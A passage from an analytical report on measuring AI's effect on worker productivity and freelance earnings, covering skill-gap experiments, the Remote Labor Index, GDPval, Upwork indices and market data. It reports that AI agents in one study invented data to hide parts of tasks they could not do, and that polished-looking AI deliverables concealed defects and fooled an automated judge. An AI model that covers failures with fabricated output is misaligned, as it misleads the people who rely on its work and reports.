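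Using participants' actual pay would give the same answer. The researchers ranked participants within each of the four groups and paid the top third 25,000 pesos, the middle third 12,500 and the bottom third nothing. Average pay was therefore the same in every group, however much AI raised its scores. Researchers who want to calculate total earnings per minute need to base pay on a fixed standard instead of a ranking within groups.

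The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.30 standard deviations among those who had never had the assistant and by 0.20 among those who had, but the difference between these gaps was not significant. AI mainly equalized the quality of the work people submitted with its help, and there is little sign that it equalized their own understanding.

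#### Findings that point the other way

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No great equalizer*, tested a representative sample of the British public. Without AI, people with more education did no better on the tasks than people with less, so there was no education gap for AI to narrow. *Future of work*, from the Spanish university Esade, describes an experiment in which students randomly received help from ChatGPT to prepare for one-on-one debates. The AI increased inequality between the debaters. In Kenya, an AI business adviser had no significant average effect on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits, because the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

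*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found both gains and losses in an experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Chats became 1% shorter on average, and customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

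The researchers divided the agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. They estimate that the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. Top agents who used the assistant replied more slowly and spent more time in other chats, which may explain why their customers were less satisfied.

#### Why AI can narrow a gap and later widen it

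Benzell and Myers's model accounts for both patterns. In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. AI can do one of the tasks, and workers use it only when it is better at that task than they are.

Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 9 in both analysis and writing, and a weak worker has 4 in both. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at writing.

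| AI's writing skill | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

When AI writes better than the weak worker but not the strong one, only the weak worker benefits. Once AI writes better than both, they use the same text, and the strong worker's better analysis makes that text more valuable. A study with an early model could therefore find that AI reduces inequality, while a study of the same people with a newer model could find that AI increases it.

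The result also depends on whether workers who are strong in one skill are also strong in the other. Suppose the stronger worker has 16 in analysis but only 4 in writing, and the weaker one has 4 in analysis and 9 in writing. Their outputs are 8 and 6. An AI with a writing skill of 9 raises the stronger worker's output to 12 and leaves the weaker worker's at 6, so the gap grows from 2 to 6.

The choice of participant pool matters because Benzell and Myers show that skills can be negatively correlated within firms even when they are positively correlated in the population. The same AI could therefore widen gaps among one firm's staff and narrow them on a survey panel. The model's main weakness is its assumption that people use AI only when it helps, so it cannot explain the Kenyan losses or the consultants whom GPT-4 led to wrong answers.

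Even if studies consistently found that weaker workers gain most, this would not show that AI reduces inequality in society. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that these experiments compare people doing the same tasks. They provide little evidence about inequality between occupations, or between junior and senior staff who do different work.

### Mistakes in measuring who gains

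**One short task is a poor test of skill.** The correlation between the illustrators' two pictures without AI was only 0.43, so sorting artists by one picture mixes strong and weak artists and hides part of any relationship between skill and gain from AI. If the gain fell by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of true skill, it would appear to fall by only about 6 points (9 × √0.43) for each standard deviation of the score on one picture.

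Merali sorted translators by how fast they finished the first text, which can miss differences in skill. In the Argentine experiment, the two education groups took almost the same time without AI, but their quality scores differed by more than half a standard deviation.

**A grading scale's maximum can hide gains among stronger participants.** If AI would raise a weak writer from 3 to 6 and a strong one from 6 to 9, a seven-point scale records gains of 3 and 1. Among participants with AI in the Argentine experiment, 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10. The maximum may therefore explain a little of the narrowing of the gap between the groups, but most people scored below it.

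**Regression to the mean can look like a benefit of AI for low scorers.** As with the illustrators, low scorers tend to improve on the next test even without help, because bad luck contributed to their first scores. This distorts before-and-after comparisons but not comparisons between randomized groups, since low scorers without AI also tend to improve.

The Alibaba estimates may not fully remove this bias. Among agents with the assistant, the lowest fifth's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a gain of 0.80. The estimated effect is almost identical, at 0.81. Low-rated agents without the assistant should also have improved by chance, which would make the effect smaller than the gain.

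The likely size of the bias can be roughly estimated from the four weeks before the experiment, when each agent received about 33 ratings. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so an agent's average had a standard error of about 0.3. The lowest-rated fifth of agents would then rise by about 0.2 points without any help, and the highest-rated fifth would fall by about as much. The gain for weak agents is probably real but overestimated, while the loss for top agents could be mostly regression to the mean. Better evidence of harm comes from an outcome that the researchers did not use to sort the agents. Top agents' customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days, a small but statistically significant effect (p < 0.05).

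### What a large online sample can show

In an October 2024 experiment, Ju, of Johns Hopkins University, and Aral, of MIT, gave participants 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 people to work with an AI agent and 976 to work in pairs with each other. The agent, based on GPT-4o, could chat, edit text and choose or generate images. Participants learned only afterward whether their partner was a person.

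People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner. The published totals imply about 5.8 ads per person with an AI partner and 3.8 with a human one, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 40% to 60%. Other Prolific members rated the text of the ads made with AI higher and the images lower. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, those made with AI and those made with a human partner performed about equally well.

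The large sample makes the estimate precise for this kind of participant, but the gain for advertising professionals could be much smaller or larger than 50%. Ju and Aral matched the sample to the US population on gender and ethnicity, which does not ensure that participants had written ads before. A copywriter may need less help with the text and may work faster alone.

Motivation also differed from that in paid work. Participants received $9 for a session with a median length of 46 minutes, or about $12 an hour. Two of them won $100 prizes that depended on the number and quality of their ads. The prizes averaged about 9 cents per participant, whereas a freelancer who delivers weak ads may lose a client.

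The comparison is also unusual because nobody worked alone. Two people together made about 7.7 ads, more than one person working with an AI. This suggests that replacing one member of a pair with AI would cut output by a quarter and labor by half. It does not show how much AI adds to one person's work. The AI partner added 45% if one person alone could make four ads in 40 minutes, but nothing if that person could make six.

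### Making pools comparable

Reweighting can correct for a sample whose mix of people differs from the workforce being studied. Suppose 80 of 100 participants are novices, who save 30% of their time with AI, and 20 are veterans, who save 10%. The average saving is 26%. If novices make up only 40% of the profession, the researchers give each novice a weight of 0.5 and each veteran a weight of 3, and the average falls to 18%.

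Reweighting reduces precision, because 20 people now account for 60% of the estimate. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or 100² ÷ 200 = 50 people. Reweighting also works only for traits the researchers recorded and groups the sample contains. It cannot make Ju and Aral's participants representative of advertising professionals, or correct for the absence of developers who refuse to work without AI.

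A shared anchor task deals with differences in skill more directly. Every pool does the same short task without AI before random assignment, and the same graders mark all the work. Researchers can then compare a Fiverr translator and a Prolific member who both scored 4. If AI helps them equally, differences in skill probably explain why the two pools had different average gains. If not, pay, motivation or experience with AI may be responsible. Several anchor tasks are better than one, as the illustrators' grades show. Researchers should also record each person's usual hourly pay, because a fee that makes one pool try harder than another will also affect the anchor scores.

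Researchers should report the gain from AI at each level of baseline skill, comparing people with and without AI at the same level, and test whether the gains differ. They should report minutes as well as grades, because in Argentina AI narrowed the gap in scores but not in time. Benzell and Myers recommend measuring workers' skill in each part of the job and how well the AI does that part. These measurements would help predict whether a better model will narrow the gap further or start to widen it.

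## Past freelance jobs as the baseline

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to do a task without AI. Researchers can also take the human-only baseline from a job that a freelancer has already finished and been paid for. An AI agent then gets the same brief, and people compare the two results, as in the Remote Labor Index. Nobody has to give up AI for the study, and researchers can include week-long projects without paying people to repeat them. *SWE-Lancer*, which *UpBench* (2025) cites as a forerunner, also tested AI models on paid software jobs from Upwork, but graded their code with automated tests.

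### What a finished job leaves out

The baseline has a success rate of 100% by definition, because it includes only finished jobs and omits those where the freelancer gave up or the client rejected the work. A randomized human-only group would show how often people fail. If a second, equally skilled freelancer received each brief and matched the original work 60% of the time, an agent that scored 60% would be doing as well as that freelancer, although its score would look poor next to 100%.

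The freelancer could ask the client questions and revise a draft, while the agent usually gets one attempt from a written brief. The freelancer reports the hours, often long after the job ended, and the price reflects the market when the job was done. If the job dates from 2023 or later, the freelancer may have used a chatbot.

This method also has no AI-assisted group, so researchers have to use the agent's success rate and the time a person needs to check its work to calculate any time saved.

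### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 43 that suited a standardized test. They dropped work that needs physical labor, a team or regular contact with the client, and work that takes months to evaluate, such as search engine optimization. They also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding content writing lowers the agents' scores compared with the whole market, while the other exclusions probably raise them.

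The researchers then advertised on Upwork for samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, paid an average of $41 per sample and collected 550 projects. After several rounds of review and some additions from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 Upwork categories, including video, architecture, game development and data analysis.

#### Hours and prices

The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 per hour, or 36 cents per minute.

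The same freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 per hour. The two figures cover different jobs, so they need not match, but the gap could mean that freelancers submitted unusually well-paid work or misremembered it as taking less time than it did. Either would make the human baseline look more productive than these freelancers usually are. The prices were not adjusted for inflation, which makes the baseline look less productive.

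#### Judging the work

Three evaluators compare each of the agent's deliverables with the professional's, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Unlike the graders in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment, the evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. They are also trained on common faults in AI work. Both could make them stricter with the agents, though many of the faults were obvious. In the first round of tests, 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of the 8-minute video required.

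Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were accurate. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of them reviewed a random sample from 50 projects and found no wrong rejections. This puts the rate of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were close to that limit, an agent that scored 2.5% should have scored about 8%.

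#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When Mazeika and colleagues released the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so Manus automated only 1.2% of the work by value.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some press reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

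The newest models score much higher. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, which came out in November 2026. It also lists 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. If its 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% intervals estimated from that count would be roughly 1% to 5% for Manus, 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2. These do not overlap, so chance does not explain the rise.

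The rise to 15.8% reflects changes in the test conditions as well as better models. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 on computing per project, and one of the standard setups stopped them after an hour. In July 2026, the spending limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computing cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also criticized each draft and sent it back for revision.

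If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, more than the average price of the human work. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished within the limit, but any comparison with freelancers needs to include the cost of failed attempts.

#### Longer jobs were not harder

Researchers often summarize an AI model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. METR calculates time horizons in its tests of AI research skills, including those reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

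The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as the professionals' hours increased. The models failed at some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. A freelancer therefore cannot assume that AI will handle the short jobs and fail on the long ones. The type of work matters more than its length, at least across jobs as varied as these.

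#### Using AI to judge AI

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%, then used it on newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
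|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for adjustment | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress. But its errors would hurt a freelancer who relied on it. Of every 100 GPT-5.5 deliverables, the judge would approve about 18, including at least 11 that human evaluators had rejected.

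This is probably because the newer models produce work that looks good until someone opens the files. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

### Reviewing the AI's work and redoing it when it fails

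An automation rate becomes a time saving only after somebody has checked the work. Suppose a freelancer gives every job to an AI, reviews the result, and does the job by hand whenever the result isn't good enough. Let *H* be the time the job takes by hand, *R* the time needed to instruct the AI and review its work, and *p* the chance that the work passes. The freelancer always spends *R*, and spends *H* as well when the work fails. The expected time is:

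*E* = *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

The expected saving is *H* − *E* = *pH* − *R*, so the freelancer breaks even when *p* = *R* ÷ *H*. AI saves time only if its success rate is higher than review time divided by the time the job takes by hand.

For a job that takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 minutes to review, the break-even success rate is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

| Chance that the AI's work passes | Expected time | Change from 60 minutes |
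|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 min | 7% longer |
| 17% | 60 min | None |
| 50% | 40 min | 33% shorter |
| 80% | 22 min | 63% shorter |
| 100% | 10 min | 83% shorter |

If the job pays $30, a 50% success rate raises earnings from 50 to 75 cents per minute, calculated as total pay divided by total time. Averaging each job's per-minute rate would give $1.71, because half the jobs take only 10 minutes.

#### Applying it to the Remote Labor Index

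Success on the index doesn't depend on a project's length, so reviewing AI output is most likely to save time on long projects. With Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, review saves time on average if it takes less than 19 minutes for a job that takes 2 hours by hand, or less than 6.3 hours for a 40-hour job. With Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the limits are about 50 minutes and 16.5 hours.

Evaluators for the index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable in 2025. For the median project of 11.5 hours, that implies a break-even rate of under 2%, so even the first agents might have saved a little time. But the evaluators had an easier job than a freelancer would, because they could compare each deliverable with a finished professional version and stop at the first serious flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation to take longer as the AI's work improves and its faults become harder to find.

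#### What the formula leaves out

**Reviewers miss errors.** If the reviewer in the 60-minute example accepts 20% of the bad results, and each one later takes 180 minutes of corrections and apologies, the expected time at a 50% success rate rises from 40 minutes to 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180) = 52 minutes. This removes more than half of the time saved. People often accept polished but wrong work, as the consultants with GPT-4 did on the brand case.

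**A failed draft can still save time.** If repairing it takes 30 minutes instead of the full 60, the expected time in the same example is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 minutes, provided the reviewer catches every error. A freelancer who can also predict which jobs the AI will fail can avoid wasted reviews by doing those jobs by hand from the start.

**A checklist score is not a success rate.** Epoch AI, a research organization, tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models earned an average of 65% of the available points (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the organization's standard for employees in a follow-up test the next month. A person would have to finish or redo work that earns 65% of the points, so using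 0.65 as *p* would greatly overstate the time saved.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) estimates time and cost savings with this kind of calculation. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created its tasks from their own work and supplied their own deliverables. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the professional's deliverable with an AI model's, without knowing which was which.

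The time and cost analysis covers 220 tasks. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, at an estimated cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 needed a few minutes per task, and the experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's about 39% of the time.

| How people use GPT-5 | Speed compared with working by hand | Cost compared with working by hand |
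|---|---|---|
| Accept its first answer without review | 90 times as fast | 474 times cheaper |
| Review it once, and redo the task by hand if it fails | 1.12 times as fast | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Keep asking and reviewing until an answer passes | 1.39 times as fast | 1.63 times cheaper |

For the second row, the formula adds GPT-5's 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance of 404 more minutes, which comes to about 360 minutes. The first row leaves out the three answers in five that fell short, so it shows how fast the model produces text but is a poor guide to how fast anyone finishes the job.

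GPT-4o fell below the break-even point. Its work passed only about one time in eight, while reviewing it took 27% as long as doing the task by hand. Reviewing once and redoing the failures would have cut the experts' speed to 0.87 times what it was without AI. Even if a model's work always passed, a 109-minute review would mean people could work only about 3.6 times as fast.

The third row assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of passing, so the expected time is the time for one attempt and its review divided by *p*. This is faster than working by hand when *p* is greater than *R* ÷ *H*, the same break-even point as before. But an AI model often fails repeatedly on the same task because it lacks some skill the task requires. Somebody who kept asking for a 3D model that the AI could not build would never finish, so the gain of 1.39 times is probably too high for a real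 workload.

GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index at release. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the index has many projects in video, 3D design and audio. The benchmarks also define success differently, and the model had different tools in each. An estimate of time saved therefore applies only to jobs like those in the benchmark it came from.

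### Upwork's index

In November 2025, Upwork announced the first results of its Human+Agent Productivity Index, which tests how agents perform when an expert helps them instead of only accepting or rejecting their work (Upwork, 2025). Three agents, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted more than 300 client projects that freelancers had already completed on the site. Expert freelancers wrote a checklist for each project, graded the agents' work and gave feedback in rounds of about 20 minutes, and the agents then tried again. Upwork reports that feedback raised completion rates by up to 70% compared with agents working alone.

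That figure is the largest gain, not the average, and it appears to be relative. A rise from 30% to 51% would count as 70%, and so would a rise from 10% to 17%. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, an article about the index, says that agents working alone completed between 4% and 68% of the projects they attempted, and that feedback took much more time and did not make success reliable.

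Feedback saves the expert time only if the job is long enough. Suppose one 20-minute round raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 51%, and the expert does the job by hand if the agent still fails. If the job takes *H* minutes by hand, the round saves 0.21 × *H* minutes of manual work on average, which is more than the 20 minutes spent on feedback only if *H* is more than 95. If the same improvement takes two rounds, *H* has to be more than 190.

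Many of the projects may have been shorter than that. Upwork chose simple, well-defined work that agents had a reasonable chance of completing. According to Upwork, virtually all the projects cost under $500, and such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the site. About 90% had budgets between $10 and $200. At $40 per hour, a single 20-minute round costs more than a $10 project pays. The recorded durations, from nine hours to more than 100 days, don't show how long the work took, because a $200 project that stayed open for 100 days did not involve 100 days of work.

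The index also does not compare an expert working with an agent to an expert working alone. The original freelancers finished every project, so the open question is whether an expert would finish sooner with an agent's help, which completion rates for agents don't measure.

Upwork has a commercial interest in the result because it earns money when clients hire its freelancers. Its technology chief, Andrew Rabinovich, told VentureBeat that the findings support the company's belief that people and AI will work together. The finding that feedback helps is plausible, because an expert who points out a missing file or a wrong format gives the agent information it lacked. Upwork's interest gives readers more reason to question the emphasis on the largest gain and the lack of a group of experts working alone than to doubt that feedback helps.

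### Agents and hired freelancers on the same tasks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford avoided some of these gaps in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) by hiring people to do the same work as AI agents. They recruited 48 workers through Upwork and recorded how the workers and several agents carried out 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The human times come from recordings of the workers' screens and actions, so they do not rely on memory.

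The agents took 88.3% less time than the workers and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, at roughly $1 to $2.40 per task compared with about $25 for a person. But the agents' work was worse, and some of it contained invented data that hid the parts they could not do. They also wrote code for nearly everything, including design work that people did by eye in graphics programs. The savings leave out the time needed to find and correct the invented data, so they resemble the first row of the GDPval table.

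About a quarter of the workers used AI tools on their own initiative. Those who used AI for some steps of a task and did the rest themselves worked 24.3% faster than workers who used no AI. Those who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, because they spent so long checking and fixing the result.

The review-and-redo formula shows how the slowdown could happen. If instructing the AI and checking its work took 40% as long as doing the task by hand, a 17.7% slowdown would mean the AI's work passed review about 22% of the time. Using AI for single steps reduces the risk of a slowdown, because the person sees each result before building on it and has less to redo when one is wrong.

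The evidence for this difference is weak, however. Only about a dozen of the 48 workers used AI, and about three quarters of those used it for only part of the task, so the slowdown is based on the roughly three people who delegated everything. The workers also chose whether and how to use AI, and those who delegated everything may have been the ones who found the task hardest. A firmer answer would require researchers to randomly assign freelancers to work without AI, use it for particular steps or delegate the whole job, and to time all three groups until the work was acceptable.

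## What a gain per minute says about income

Even if researchers timed freelancers until their work was acceptable, earnings per minute would not be a wage, because the researchers set the price and keep it the same with or without AI. Merali paid consultants $15 for an acceptable report whether it took 5 minutes or 50, so every minute AI saved raised their earnings per minute. A real client may notice that reports now take less time and offer $10 for the next one. A freelancer's income also depends on how many jobs clients offer and how many hours the freelancer spends on unpaid work such as writing proposals.

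### Who keeps the time saved

A freelancer whose typical job takes 10 hours and pays $400, either as a fixed price or at $40 an hour, might finish it in 6 hours with AI. At $40 an hour, the 4 hours saved are worth $160.

| Contract | Client pays | Freelancer earns per hour | Who keeps the $160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either type, without AI | $400 | $40.00 | No saving yet |
| Fixed price stays at $400 | $400 | $66.67 | Freelancer |
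| Fixed price falls to $320 | $320 | $53.33 | Half each |
| Fixed price falls to $240 | $240 | $40.00 | Client |
| Hourly rate stays at $40 | $240 | $40.00 | Client |
| Hourly rate rises to $66.67 | $400 | $66.67 | Freelancer |

If a fixed price stays the same, the freelancer's hourly earnings rise by 67%. Experiments that pay a set fee per task match this case. Under an hourly contract, the client's bill immediately falls by $160, and the freelancer's 4 freed hours add to income only if another client pays for them. Raising the hourly rate would recover the money, but clients who compare freelancers by rate may hire somebody cheaper.

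A freelancer paid a fixed price keeps the full gain from working faster only while that price holds. Once rivals also finish in 6 hours, one of them can bid $300 and still earn $50 an hour, more than before AI. If bidding lowers the price to $240, freelancers are back at $40 an hour and clients get the whole saving.

At that price, a freelancer who used to do four jobs in a 40-hour week needs between six and seven to earn the same $1,600. If only four are available, weekly income falls to $960 for 24 hours' work. The lower price may attract more clients, but the number of jobs has to rise by 67% to keep income the same. An experiment can't show whether it would rise that much, because the researchers supply the tasks.

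Unpaid time also reduces the gain. If finding each $400 job takes 2 hours, then counting that time, the freelancer earned $33 an hour without AI and earns $50 with it, a gain of 50% instead of 67%.

Most freelance jobs may start out with a fixed price, which favors the freelancer. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) report in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* that 61% of the contracts in their large Upwork sample had a fixed price and 39% were hourly. Later income depends on how prices and the number of jobs change, which only market data can show.

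### Jobs and prices on freelance sites

Experiments and market records each miss something that the other measures.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task experiments | How AI changes minutes and grades at a set price | Later changes in prices and the number of jobs |
| Freelance site records | Contracts, posted prices and earnings on the site | Minutes spent on fixed-price jobs, and income from elsewhere |
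| Payroll records | Total pay and hours | Time spent on each task |

#### Earnings after ChatGPT

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the Upwork histories of about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to study their incomes. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less affected group from the change in the more affected one. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown on the site.

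After ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the comparison group. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss was roughly $10 a month. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, which suggests pay per job dropped by about 3% or some of the best-paid jobs disappeared.

The researchers found nearly the same losses among designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, with 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings. This makes it more likely that AI caused the losses in both groups, since the image generators came out at a different time and affected different people.

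Highly rated and experienced freelancers lost more than others. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers suggest that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce similar work, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. They also write that the losses kept growing over the six to eight months after the tools' release.

These results do not contradict the experiments. The Upwork data had no hours for fixed-price jobs and incomplete hours for hourly ones, so Hui and colleagues could not calculate earnings per minute for the whole sample. A writer who earned 5% less per month may have earned more per hour and worked fewer hours. The study also leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by April 2023 and any income earned outside Upwork.

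Demand later fell by larger amounts in some fields. The Oxford Internet Institute analyzed more than three million postings on a freelance site and reported in January 2025 that demand for skills such as writing and translating had dropped by 20% to 50% relative to the overall market trend. Merali's translators took 31% less time per text with AI, which at an unchanged fee means 45% more per minute. But a translator who gained that much speed and received 30% fewer texts at the same fee would still earn 30% less from translation.

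#### Whether prices fell

Average prices are hard to interpret when the mix of jobs is changing. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, an article about another study of postings, reports that budgets for jobs that AI could automate rose by 5.71% after ChatGPT's release. Clients also asked for 2.18% more skills, so the remaining jobs may have been harder.

For example, if clients post five jobs at $50 and five at $200, the average price is $125. If they then use a chatbot for three of the $50 jobs instead of hiring freelancers, the average price of the remaining seven is $157. The average rises by 26% although no client raised a price.

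The same article reports 8.57% more applications per posting, which lowers the average applicant's chance of winning a job by about 8%. Freelancers therefore spend more unpaid time on proposals for each job they get.

Recent data suggest that small jobs are becoming fewer, but not lower-priced. GigRadar (2026), a company that tracks Upwork postings, found that the median price of fixed-price jobs under $500 went from $74.90 in the first quarter of 2026 to $74.62 in the second, while the number of jobs fell by 12.9%. One quarter is a short period, though, and the figures don't show whether clients now expect more work for $75.

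Simple creative work with AI shows the opposite pattern. The training company Enterprise DNA, summarizing Upwork's 2026 figures, reports that new contracts for such work grew by 90% while pay per contract fell by 13%, which implies that clients spent about 65% more in total. If AI cut the time per contract by 40%, a freelancer would still earn 45% more per hour at the lower price (0.87 ÷ 0.60 = 1.45). If it cut the time by less than 13%, the freelancer would earn less per hour. Upwork's figures do not include time per contract, so it is unclear whether hourly earnings rose or fell.

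#### Whether clients care more about price

Siddiq and Zhang studied how clients choose freelancers. They followed 49,610 people who had won at least one Upwork contract in 2022, across 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each person would win, using their posted hourly rate and the rest of their profile, such as education, work history and ratings, and then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions.

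After ChatGPT's release, the parts of a freelancer's profile other than price became 7.8% less important in the work most exposed to AI, compared with work that had no exposure. Price became 1.1% more important. UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine from the business school where both researchers work, reports that by early 2026 the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles had shrunk by 10.3%, and cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed work.

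This is moderate evidence that competition is pushing savings toward clients. A freelancer who keeps charging $400 for 6 hours' work is more likely to lose the job to somebody who charges $320 if clients see the two as interchangeable. But the researchers counted contracts, not dollars, and saw each person's hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so they can't show that anyone cut their prices. They also acknowledge that clients may have started posting different kinds of jobs, which would change who gets hired even if clients judged freelancers as before.

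### Why AI-related work seems to pay 40% more

Upwork claimed in 2025 that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour, which led to headlines such as ProPakistani's *AI is Helping Freelancers Earn 40% More Than Others* (2025). Upwork did not describe any adjustment for occupation, experience or location, so the gap could exist even if AI raised nobody's pay.

Suppose programmers charge $60 an hour and writers charge $30, and neither group charges more for AI-related work. If 80% of the people doing AI-related work are programmers, their average rate is $54. If 30% of the other freelancers are programmers, their average rate is $39. The AI-related group earns 38% more per hour, entirely because a larger share of its members are programmers.

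The November 2026 report by OpenAI and Upwork made a fairer comparison, adjusting for the subcategory of work and the month of posting. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on a small business news site, gives the main figures, which cover data up to April 2026:

| AI-related work compared with other work | Difference |
|---|---|
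| Budget for fixed-price postings | About 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The larger budgets therefore probably reflect larger projects more than higher hourly pay. If AI-related fixed-price projects also took 41% more hours, a 52% higher budget would mean only about 8% more per hour (1.52 ÷ 1.41 = 1.08). This estimate is rough because the budgets and hours come from different contracts.

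The 1.5% and the 40% are not exactly comparable either. The 1.5% describes the rates clients posted, the 40% describes what freelancers received, and the two reports may define AI-related work differently. Still, the gap nearly disappears when researchers compare similar jobs, which is good evidence that most of the 40% reflects the type of work. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit when people believe AI work pays well, so their small hourly figure is more credible.

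Even the adjusted figures do not measure the effect of using AI, because many freelancers use chatbots for jobs that never mention AI. Enterprise DNA's summary of Upwork's new July index (Upwork, 2026) gives a 34% hourly gap between freelancers who do AI-related work and those "not incorporating AI", which again confuses doing AI-related work with using AI.

### The Danish payroll study

Freelance sites cover only a small part of the labor market. For employees, the best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including software development, teaching, accounting and journalism.

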